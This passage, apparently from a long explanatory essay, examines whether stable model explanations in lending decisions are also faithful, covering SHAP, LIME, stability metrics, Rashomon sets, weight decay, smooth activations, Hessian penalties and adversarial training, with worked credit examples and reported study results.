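# Robust model design and the trustworthiness of explanations in high-stakes decisions

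## What would make an explanation good evidence for a decision?

Explainable machine learning studies methods for showing why a statistical model produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions to the people affected and to show regulators that they followed the rules. Many of the explanations change even when nothing about the person has changed. Engineers have several ways to build models whose explanations are more stable, and stable explanations look more dependable. It is harder to establish whether they are also better evidence, partly because "trustworthy" can mean several things.

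Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model trained on past borrowers. In March it refuses an applicant and gives her card utilisation, the share of her credit card limits she has used, as the main reason. In April the lender retrains the model, as it does every month, and runs the same application again. It still refuses her, but the main reason is now her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on debt payments.

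Suppose, for example, that the model adds up risk points and the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 1.5 points above the average applicant.

| Feature | Her excess over the average | March weight | March contribution | April weight | April contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.40 (80% against 40%) | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Debt ratio | 0.20 (45% against 25%) | 4 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
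| Late payments | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 2.3 |

Her score is the same in both months, as is the score of every other applicant whose utilisation differs from the average by twice as much as their debt ratio does. People who use more of their card limits tend to have more debt overall, and if most past borrowers are close to that two-to-one relationship, both sets of weights fit the data almost equally well. Which reason comes first then depends on chance differences in training.

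In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give nearly the same case as an illustration. When a credit model is retrained 20 times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices in training), income can come out as the top driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. However, the paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and they rank features by importance over all cases, whereas a refused applicant needs the reason for her own refusal.

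### The kinds of explanation

The contribution columns in the table are attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one output. They are the simplest instance of SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For a model that just adds up weighted features, and assuming the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In most models in use, a feature's effect depends on which others are already known, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the features could be added. If high utilisation adds 1.0 points when the debt ratio is unknown and 0.4 when it is known, its SHAP value in a two-feature model is 0.7. The values always sum to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

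LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates random variations on the case, collects the model's output for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the closer variations. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. For an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. A radiologist would see a bright patch over part of a scan.

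A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Under the March model, the applicant would have got her loan with card utilisation of 53%, because her total would have fallen to 1.49. If she pays her cards down to that level and applies again in April, her total under the new model is 1.76 and the lender refuses her again.

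She usually receives a reason code in the post, a short phrase such as "card utilisation too high", which the lender often bases on the top-ranked feature in an attribution. Some countries legally require lenders to give such reasons. Because the attribution scores are reduced to a short phrase, a modest change in them can produce an entirely different phrase.

### Four claims inside "trustworthy"

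Someone who calls the March explanation trustworthy may mean that it is stable, so that a rerun or a retraining would give the same explanation. They may mean that it is faithful, so that the model in use did add more points for utilisation than for anything else. They may mean that heavy card use is associated with default among real borrowers, or even causes it. Or they may mean that the explanation helps a loan officer make a better decision, or helps the applicant choose a better next step.

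Each of these can fail while others hold. In the invented example, the table is faithful in both months because it is the model written out, yet the order of reasons changes when the model is retrained. If a model has picked up a quirk of old data, a faithful explanation will describe the model accurately but still be a poor guide to borrowers. A loan officer may also ignore a correct explanation, or treat it as a reason to stop checking.

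A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. Suppose software sent every refused applicant the same ranking of factors, with late payments first, then card utilisation, then debt ratio. The ranking would be perfectly stable, because no change of input, seed or data would alter it, but it would contain no information about any applicant. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) show formally in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the explanation that minimises sensitivity is a "vacuous constant" one.

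They pair sensitivity with a measure of infidelity. To calculate it, one changes the input, squares the difference between the output change that the explanation implies and the one that actually occurs, and averages the result over many such changes. Under the March model, cutting utilisation by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, and cutting the debt ratio by 0.1 lowers it by 0.4. If the constant explanation gives these features weights of 2 and 1, it implies drops of 0.2 and 0.1, and its average squared error is 0.05. The model's real weights, 3 and 4, have an error of zero. Both sets of weights are the same for every applicant and therefore perfectly stable, so no stability score can distinguish the exact explanation from the empty one.

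Real software can come close to this. Computing SHAP values requires filling in the features that count as "absent", usually with values from a background sample of other cases. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced a random background sample of 100 cases with 100 cluster averages (the K-Means option). The explanations then varied much less from run to run, but they also moved away from those produced with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on a large credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations differed from that reference in their top three features by more than a set threshold, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. Hwang and colleagues do not call this plain error, because a compressed background defines a slightly different quantity. Still, a lender who chose K-Means for its stability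 would be sending out different reasons from those the full training data would give.

### Stable against what?

A claim that an explanation is stable means little unless we know what was changed. The most studied case is a small change to the input. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the two versions look alike. The classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed drastically. Counterfactual explanations have a similar requirement. According to the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), two similar applicants with the same outcome should receive similar advice. If they do not, this raises a question of fairness as well as engineering.

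An explanation's stability under small changes of input is little evidence that it will survive retraining with another seed or another sample of data. With either model in the table, the order of her two main reasons cannot reverse if her utilisation and debt ratio move by a combined distance of up to 0.05. The order reversed between March and April entirely because the model was retrained.

What makes this possible is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same task. In symbols, if L is the error and f* the best model, the set holds every model f with

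L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that one is prepared to overlook. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varies ε and records how far the most important features of the qualifying models coincide. The March and April models belong to one such set. Accuracy gives no ground for preferring either, and each training run picks a member more or less by chance.

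The explainer also introduces randomness. Exact SHAP values require a sum over 2^(d−1) combinations for each of d features, so general-purpose software estimates them by sampling. LIME samples by design. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives little weight to samples far from the case being explained. Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treated this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Repeated runs are now a standard check. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), for example, runs each explainer 50 times per case.

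Hwang and colleagues give an example from German Credit, a dataset of about a thousand loan applicants, in which a neural network rejects an applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run, on the same trained model and application, lists three different features: savings, checking account and credit history. The example is not typical of German Credit, where, with the same type of network, the most common top feature ranked first in roughly 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, however, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. The researchers' comparison of sources suggests that model training usually contributes more of the disagreement on small datasets, and the explainer contributes more on large ones. A lender who wants to reduce the variation needs to know which source is larger, because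 a more stable model will not remove variation that comes from the explainer.

The last case is drift, the slow change of borrowers and economies. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, point out that anyone who uses past data to guide future decisions assumes that the data stay relevant to that future. When conditions drift, a changed explanation may be correct. If interest rates have doubled, a high debt ratio probably matters more than it did, and an unchanged ranking would be out of date. The monthly retraining in the example changes both the data and the random seed. To separate their effects, the lender would have to retrain on the old data with a new seed and see whether the reasons still swap.

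### Measuring the change

The simplest measure counts the features that two explanations have in common at the top:

top-k overlap = (features in both top-k lists) / k

Two top-three lists that share two features have an overlap of 2/3. Hwang and colleagues use a related measure, Jaccard distance, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists and subtracts the result from one. For these lists, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The refused applicant's top-three overlap between March and April is 1, because the same three features appear both times, but her top-one overlap is 0. The choice of k, the number of top features compared, can therefore make her March and April explanations look identical or completely different.

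Rank correlation uses the whole order. With n features, and d the difference between a feature's two ranks, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

and Kendall's is (C − D) / (C + D), where C counts the pairs of features that keep their order and D the pairs that reverse it. With her three features the swap gives a Spearman correlation of 0.5. In a model with ten features, where everything below the top two stays in place, the same swap gives 0.99 for Spearman and 0.96 for Kendall. Both figures would pass for excellent stability in a validation report, and the letter to the applicant would still have changed.

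Other measures work on the scores themselves. Write E(x) for the attribution at input x, as a list of numbers, and ‖·‖ for the ordinary length of such a list. Yeh and colleagues define

max-sensitivity = the largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ within distance r of x

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the distance between x′ and x before taking the maximum, which gives the change per unit of distance rather than the total change. Suppose a more complicated model gives our applicant attributions of (1.2, 0.8, 0.3) and gives the worst neighbour within the radius (0.9, 1.2, 0.3). The max-sensitivity is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

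A difficulty with both is that they penalise an explanation for moving even where the model's output has moved too. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary where the model behaves differently, and they divide by the change in output:

relative output stability = the largest value of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / |h(x) − h(x′)|

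Here h is the model's raw score, x′ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class, and a small floor prevents division by zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. The neighbour above has a relative change of 0.56 in its attributions and a total score of 2.4 against the applicant's 2.3, so the ratio is 5.6. A second neighbour, with attributions of (0.9, 0.4, 0.3), has the same max-sensitivity distance of 0.5 and the same relative change of 0.56. But its score is 1.6, a difference of 0.7 from the applicant's, so the ratio is only 0.8. The first neighbour is the worrying one, because its explanation changed substantially while its score hardly changed. The formula also has a weakness. If a feature's attribution goes from 0.01 to 0.03, that counts as a change of 200%, although no one would have mentioned the feature in a letter.

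*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) moves the condition on output into the definition of "similar", so that x′ qualifies for the test only if its score is also within a set margin of the original's. The choice among all these measures can change the result. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on Give Me Some Credit, the straight-line distance between attributions almost never exceeded their reference level for serious disagreement. On the same comparisons, differences between the top-three lists exceeded the reference level for that measure in 10% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and how they sampled the background. Since reason codes come from the top of a ranking, lenders need measures that compare the top-ranked features.

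### Smoothing the model and smoothing the explanation

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical definitions, distinguishes two ways to make an explanation steadier under small changes of input. One is to smooth the model, which means changing the deployed function so that its outputs vary more gradually. The other is to leave the model alone and smooth the explanation by averaging the attributions of many nearby inputs.

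Suppose a model adds nothing to the score for utilisation up to 70% and then 5 points per unit above it. The slope, a common raw attribution, is 0 for someone at 69% and 5 for someone at 71%. Averaging the slope over ten percentage points on either side gives far steadier values, 2.25 and 2.75, without changing any lending decision. Averaging the score itself over the same window smooths the model instead, and produces the same slopes at 69% and 71%. But it also raises the score at 70% from 0 to 0.125, so an applicant near the cut-off could get a different decision.

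The same two numbers give the true slope at that point for the smoothed model, but for the original they describe a neighbourhood, and no applicant at 69% faces a slope of 2.25. This is not necessarily a flaw. Yeh and colleagues found that restrained averaging mostly lowered infidelity as well as sensitivity, because their test of fidelity makes sizeable changes to the input, and the slope at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of such changes. Neither smoothing the model nor averaging the explanation directly addresses the retraining problem.

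### Why stability often counts as a minimum requirement

Yu and Kumbier call stability "a prerequisite for knowledge" and make it one of three minimum requirements for data analysis, along with computability and predictability, which serves as a check against reality. They consider a result stable if it stays acceptably consistent under appropriate perturbations of the data or the model, where "appropriate" means justified by knowledge of the subject. Checking stability helps show whether another analyst, making different but equally defensible choices, would have reached a similar conclusion. The random seed is a clear example of such a choice, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. If the main reason given for a refusal changes with the seed, that reason is partly an artifact of the seed. A more recent account, *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*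 (2025), recommends checking stability as often as resources allow and documenting each check.

In the classic statement on explanations of single predictions, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They reasoned that an explanation can be used in place of the model for nearby cases only if it stays roughly constant around the point it explains. They also asked why an explanation should be stable when the model is not. *ExSum* (2022) notes that a decision tree that splits at 3 may treat inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 by entirely different rules. A correct explanation would then have to change abruptly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone who wants to understand the thing being modelled should ask for explanations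 even more stable than the model. Unstable models don't account for all unstable explanations, though. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that most methods at the time gave unstable explanations even where the underlying model was robust.

Different kinds of stability support different claims. If two runs of an explainer on one fixed model give different values for a quantity that has a single correct value, at least one of them is wrong, so stability under resampling is a minimum requirement for faithfulness. Stability under retraining is not required for faithfulness, because the March and April reasons can each be an exact account of the model that produced them. A lender who has to state what its model did in March can truthfully say "card utilisation". Stability under retraining becomes a requirement once someone wants to use the reason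 beyond that one model, for instance to tell the applicant what makes borrowers risky or what she should change before she applies again.

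## How do weight decay, smooth activations and adversarial training steady an explanation?

Engineers can steady a neural network's explanations by changing how they build and train it. Weight decay and smooth activation functions lower the network's curvature, as does penalizing curvature directly. Adversarial training makes the network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, and alters the explanations as a side effect. All of these methods are designed for stability when the input changes, so they do more for a loan applicant whose figures change slightly than for one whose lender retrains its model.

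### Why curvature matters

The simplest attribution for a neural network is its gradient, a list with one slope per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes with that feature. Curvature is the rate at which the slopes themselves change as the input changes. The Hessian matrix contains these rates, with a row and a column for each feature. In a model that uses card utilisation and debt ratio, one entry is the rate at which the utilisation slope changes as the debt ratio rises. The Frobenius norm measures the matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), it is √15, or about 3.9.

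Now move in a straight line from an input x to a nearby input x′. Over each small step, the gradient changes by the Hessian times the step. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in the explanation:

∇g(x′) − ∇g(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt

Here g is the model's score, ∇g its gradient and H its Hessian. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its norm, so if H* is the largest norm anywhere along the line,

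‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ H* × ‖x′ − x‖

If H* is 3.9 and an applicant's figures move by a distance of 0.1, her slopes change by 0.39 at most.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, also derived the bound for curved paths because they had attackers in mind. An attacker alters an input step by step until the explanation looks quite different but the prediction has hardly changed. They suggest that someone could use this in credit to make a decision appear to have rested on a forbidden feature. The bound covers any change of the given size, whether it comes from an attacker or from chance.

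### Three ways to lower the bound

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through an activation function. Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Hessian norm of such a network. The bound is a sum of products of the layers' weight norms and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. Smaller weights or an activation function with smaller derivatives therefore lower the limit on how much the explanation can change.

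Weight decay shrinks the weights. At every training step the update subtracts a small fraction of each weight along with the usual correction:

w → w − α × (∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the error, α the step size and λ the strength of the decay. Engineers have long used it because it often improves predictions on new data.

Smooth activations deal with kinks. The popular ReLU function leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus replaces the corner with a curve:

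softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, and its second derivative never exceeds β/4. As β grows, the curve approaches ReLU. In the earlier example, the score adds nothing for utilisation up to 70% and 5 points per unit above it. Replacing the kink with a softplus of β = 10 changes the slopes at 69% and 71% from 0 and 5 to about 2.4 and 2.6. It also raises the score at 70% from 0 to 0.35, which could tip a decision near the cut-off. With β = 100, the score rises by only 0.03, but the slopes are further apart, at 1.3 and 3.7.

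The third method adds the squared Hessian norm, multiplied by a strength ζ, to the error that training minimises. Computing the norm exactly would take one backward pass through the network for every input pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the squared norm by drawing a random vector v and differentiating v · ∇g, because the squared length of the result equals the squared norm on average. An estimate from a single draw was typically off by about 6%.

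This penalty does not work on ReLU networks, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The paper gives a separate bound for them that depends on the weights and on the number of kinks the path crosses, so weight decay lowers the bound for ReLU networks too.

### A one-layer example

For a single softplus unit, g(x) = softplus(w · x), the bound reduces to

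change in gradient ≤ (β/4) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the same expression for any smooth activation, with its largest second derivative in place of β/4. For a distance of 0.1 it gives:

| β | Weight norm | Largest change in gradient | Largest possible gradient | Change relative to that gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 50% |
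| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |

Halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter, but it also halves the largest gradient the unit can have, so the bound only halves relative to the size of the explanation. Reducing β from 10 to 2 cuts the bound to a fifth without changing the largest gradient, so the relative reduction is also fivefold.

The bound describes the worst case. With one feature, β = 10 and a weight of 2, moving the input from −0.05 to 0.05 crosses the bend in the activation and changes the slope by 0.92, close to the bound of 1.0. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6, where the activation is almost straight, changes the slope by less than 0.0001.

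A low β does not guarantee a steady explanation if the weights can grow to compensate. A unit with β = 10 and a weight of 2 computes the same function as one with β = 2, a weight of 10 and an output multiplied by 0.2. Dombrowski and colleagues work out this equivalence and find that the weights did not compensate in training, since networks trained from scratch with different values of β ended up with similar weight norms.

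A single unit also cannot show a change in the order of the features, which matters most for reason codes. Its gradient is always a multiple of the same weight vector, so only the scale changes between inputs. With two units, the pattern of slopes across features can change too. In a two-unit ReLU example from the same paper, the slope for the second feature goes from −0.71 to +0.71 along a path where the output stays constant.

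Integrated gradients, another common attribution method, averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Bhusal and colleagues show that the bound for integrated gradients has an additional term, the largest slope of the activation times the weight norm. This term remains even when the curvature is zero, which is reasonable because in a purely additive credit model, the contributions of an applicant's figures should change when the figures do.

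### What happened on small photographs

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the three methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained more than 140 versions of one small network, added random noise to the 10,000 test images, and correlated each gradient map with the map for the noisy copy. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern did not change. These are some of the results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

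| Network | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10), same weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.5% | 0.88 |

Moderate weight decay improved both the stability of explanations and the network's accuracy. Each method lowered accuracy when applied more strongly. With the strongest Hessian penalty, accuracy was 82.7%.

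Two other networks in the experiment support the point about scale. One had strong weight decay and no Hessian penalty, and the other had a Hessian penalty and no weight decay. They had similar average Hessian norms (9.5 and 8.5) and similar accuracies (about 86%), but the correlation was 0.64 for the first and 0.84 for the second. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the curvature, and a correlation ignores changes of scale. A developer who reports only a smaller Hessian norm may therefore be overstating how much steadier the explanations are.

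Combining all three methods also made other explainers steadier. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network by fixed rules. These results show typical behaviour under random noise. The experiments did not use optimised attacks, so only the theory covers the worst case. The experiments also did not test whether the steadier maps were more faithful.

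### Keeping the top features on top

Even a small overall change in the attributions can reorder the top features, which supply the reason codes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* that lowering the Hessian norm is not enough to prevent this, because whether two features swap places also depends on the initial gap between their attributions.

Suppose the slope for utilisation is 3.0 and the slope for debt ratio is 2.6, and the Hessian is the one from the earlier example, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The difference between the rows is (2, −1), which has length √5, or about 2.24, so the 0.4 gap between the slopes can shrink by at most about 2.24 per unit of distance. If the Hessian stays the same nearby, the slopes keep their order for any input change smaller than 0.4/2.24, or about 0.18. Doubling the gap or halving the difference between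 the rows would raise this limit to about 0.36.

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced R2ET, a training method built on this idea. R2ET adds two terms to the usual error, one that rewards large gaps between the top k features and the rest, and a Hessian penalty. To test it, the researchers searched for small changes to the input that would push features out of the top k without changing the predicted class, then measured the overlap between the top k before and after. They set k to 8 for Adult (incomes from a census), Bank (responses to a bank's marketing) and COMPAS (reoffending), which are tables with 16 to 28 features, and to 50 for CIFAR-10.

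| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 66.5% |
| Weight decay | 91.7% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 64.2% |
| Softplus | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 77.1% |
| R2ET | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| R2ET without its Hessian term | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 67.3% |

On the three tabular datasets, which are closer to a lender's data than photographs are, the Hessian penalty alone left the top features slightly less stable than ordinary training did. Softplus did well on all three. On COMPAS, the number of steps an attacker needed to displace a top feature correlated at 0.89 with the average gap around that case, but at only 0.06 with the Hessian norm.

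Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since two random lists of eight features would share half their features on COMPAS and 29% on Adult, on average. The perfect score on Bank also came from a weak model, with an AUC of about 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

The benefit can disappear when the explainer changes. Chen and colleagues trained models using gradients as the explanation, then repeated the attack on integrated gradients. On Adult, the overlap was 71.8% for the ordinary model and 54.0% for R2ET, and every other training method they compared also scored below the ordinary model. But on COMPAS, R2ET raised the overlap from 94.7% to 100%. A lender would therefore have to run the test with the explainer it uses.

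At each training step, R2ET also protects the ranking produced by the previous step, whether or not that ranking is correct. Nothing in this procedure favours one member of a Rashomon set over another, so two training runs could produce different main reasons, each very hard to change.

### Adversarial training

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it even though a person sees no difference. Adversarial training is the standard defence. For each training image, a search looks for the worst change within a fixed limit, usually by taking repeated small steps in the direction that increases the error. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, training minimises

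the average over training cases of: max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where y is the correct label and ε the most that any one pixel may change.

The limit on each pixel helps explain why the resulting saliency maps tend to be sparse. To a first approximation, an attacker can increase the error by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against that attacker therefore resembles a penalty on this sum, and such penalties tend to push small slopes towards zero.

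But a stable output does not guarantee a stable gradient. The function 0.01 × sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, yet its slope swings from +1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03. A ripple like this in a model's score could leave its decisions unchanged, but it would change a gradient explanation.

Bhusal and colleagues measured both sides of this on three image sets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (larger photographs in ten classes). On each set, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's feature maps after its first stage, mixes the blurred maps and adds them back to the originals. Because the block is part of the deployed network, it smooths the model, whereas methods such as SmoothGrad smooth the explanation.

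Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser. On a scale from 0, where all pixels count equally, to 1, where a single pixel carries everything, sparsity rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, though only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images, and the smoothing block improved this further. Relative output stability, on which higher values mean less stability, got worse:

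| Explanation and dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

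For gradient maps, smoothing recovered about two-thirds of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. The smoothed model still scores worse than the ordinary one in every row. However, the paper's comparison of filters lists the smoothed model at 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which would put it ahead of the ordinary model. Other filters gave mixed results. A plain average filter beat the ordinary network on ImageNette (2.52 for gradients and 5.03 for integrated gradients). A median filter beat it on Fashion-MNIST for gradients (10.01) but did far worse there for integrated gradients (11.94).

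Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate while the model's scores hardly move. Their measure divides the change in attributions by the change in scores, which may account for part of the effect. Suppose a small change to an image shifts an ordinary model's attributions by 40% and its scores by 0.10, for a ratio of 4. If the same change shifts a robust model's attributions by 30% and its scores by 0.05, the ratio is 6. The robust model gets a worse ratio even though its explanation changed less, because its scores are steadier. Sparse maps also contain many attributions near zero, where the measure exaggerates small shifts. Both effects would help explain why the ratios are worse but the results under random noise are better.

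Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and adding smoothing hardly changed either result. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone and to 66.6% with smoothing added. The ImageNette network trained with both makes about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. The researchers computed their explanation scores only on images that all three networks classified correctly, so the scores exclude the images that the robust networks misclassified.

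### Are the steadier explanations more faithful?

Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the pixels each map ranked highest with plausible values and measuring how far the network's performance fell. A larger fall suggests that the map found pixels the network relies on. For gradient maps, the smoothed network scored higher than the ordinary one on all three datasets, with the largest rise on ImageNette, from 0.13 to 0.19. For integrated gradients, it scored higher on two datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. These comparisons are difficult because the networks differ as well as the maps, and every map will score high on a network whose performance drops quickly when any pixels are removed.

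A study of text classifiers by Li, He and colleagues (2023), *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, shows how much robust training can matter for explanations, because it included a control. They trained language models with a method called REGEX, which has two parts. The first makes the model more robust by penalising large gradients and using a form of adversarial training that looks for the change that most alters the model's own output. The second masks the words with the lowest attributions and trains the model's attention, its internal weighting of words, to match the attributions. Predictive performance on the datasets used for training stayed within two points of ordinary training.

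The researchers scored explanations on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the model gives nearly the same output when given only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness is high if the output changes a lot when those words are removed. For IMDB film reviews, with the attribution method DeepLift, sufficiency rose from 0.36 to 0.80 and comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.62. In a separate comparison, leaving out the robustness part lowered DeepLift's comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.17. Leaving out the attention part lowered it only to 0.44, so most of the gain came from robustness.

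The control was a set of random attributions. On reviews of Amazon pantry products, sufficiency rose from 0.27 to 0.52 for integrated gradients and from 0.25 to 0.55 for randomly chosen words, so the rise does not show that the explanations became more faithful. The new model evidently needs few words of any kind to reach its usual output, and integrated gradients identified them no better than chance. Comprehensiveness for integrated gradients fell from 0.25 to 0.17, so Li and colleagues' results do not support their claim of improvements "in all settings". DeepLift did beat the control on these reviews, with a sufficiency of 0.82, but that result also calls for some caution. REGEX trains the model on texts with words masked out, so the partial texts in the test resemble that model's training data more than the ordinary model's.

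There is also some evidence that REGEX makes explanations more consistent across retraining. Li and colleagues trained four models from different random starting points and compared the top quarter of words that each highlighted. The average Jaccard similarity (one minus the Jaccard distance) was 0.49 with REGEX and 0.36 with ordinary training. This means two REGEX models shared about two-thirds of their highlighted words, compared with a little over half for ordinary models, though the remaining third still depended on the random start.

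Chen and colleagues report that three measures support the faithfulness of R2ET's explanations. Overall, the evidence suggests that robust training need not make explanations less faithful and sometimes makes them more so, but the result varies with the explainer and the data. A developer claiming better faithfulness should at least show that random attributions do not improve by the same amount.

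### How people rated the smoother maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed their gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map from each of the three networks, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the explanation was sufficient to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification.

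| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students described the ordinary maps as too noisy, and the maps from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing added little to trust beyond what adversarial training had achieved, though it had a clearer effect on which map people preferred.

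The study measured perception and did not ask the students to predict what a network would do with a new image, spot a misclassification or use a map to make a decision. The students also reported more trust in the smoothed network's classifications than in the ordinary network's, although the smoothed network misclassified about 19 to 20% of test images on both datasets, compared with 9 to 10% for the ordinary one.

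## Do sparse and interpretable models give steadier reasons?

A lender can choose a model simple enough to write out in full, with a handful of features or one curve per feature, instead of a neural network. The lender can then read the reasons for a decision directly from the model, without the random variation that a separate explainer can add. Retraining can still change those reasons, because when two features carry nearly the same information, even a simple model can credit either one.

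### How two penalties divide the credit

Regularisation often penalises a model's large weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression, and weight decay, which also limits a network's curvature, is a form of it. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and linear regression with this penalty is called the Lasso. L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, so it produces sparse models, which use few features.

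Suppose a lender gets card utilisation from two credit bureaus and the two columns are identical. The outcome equals 2 times the first column. With the columns scaled so that their average square is 1, training minimises

(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.1 × penalty

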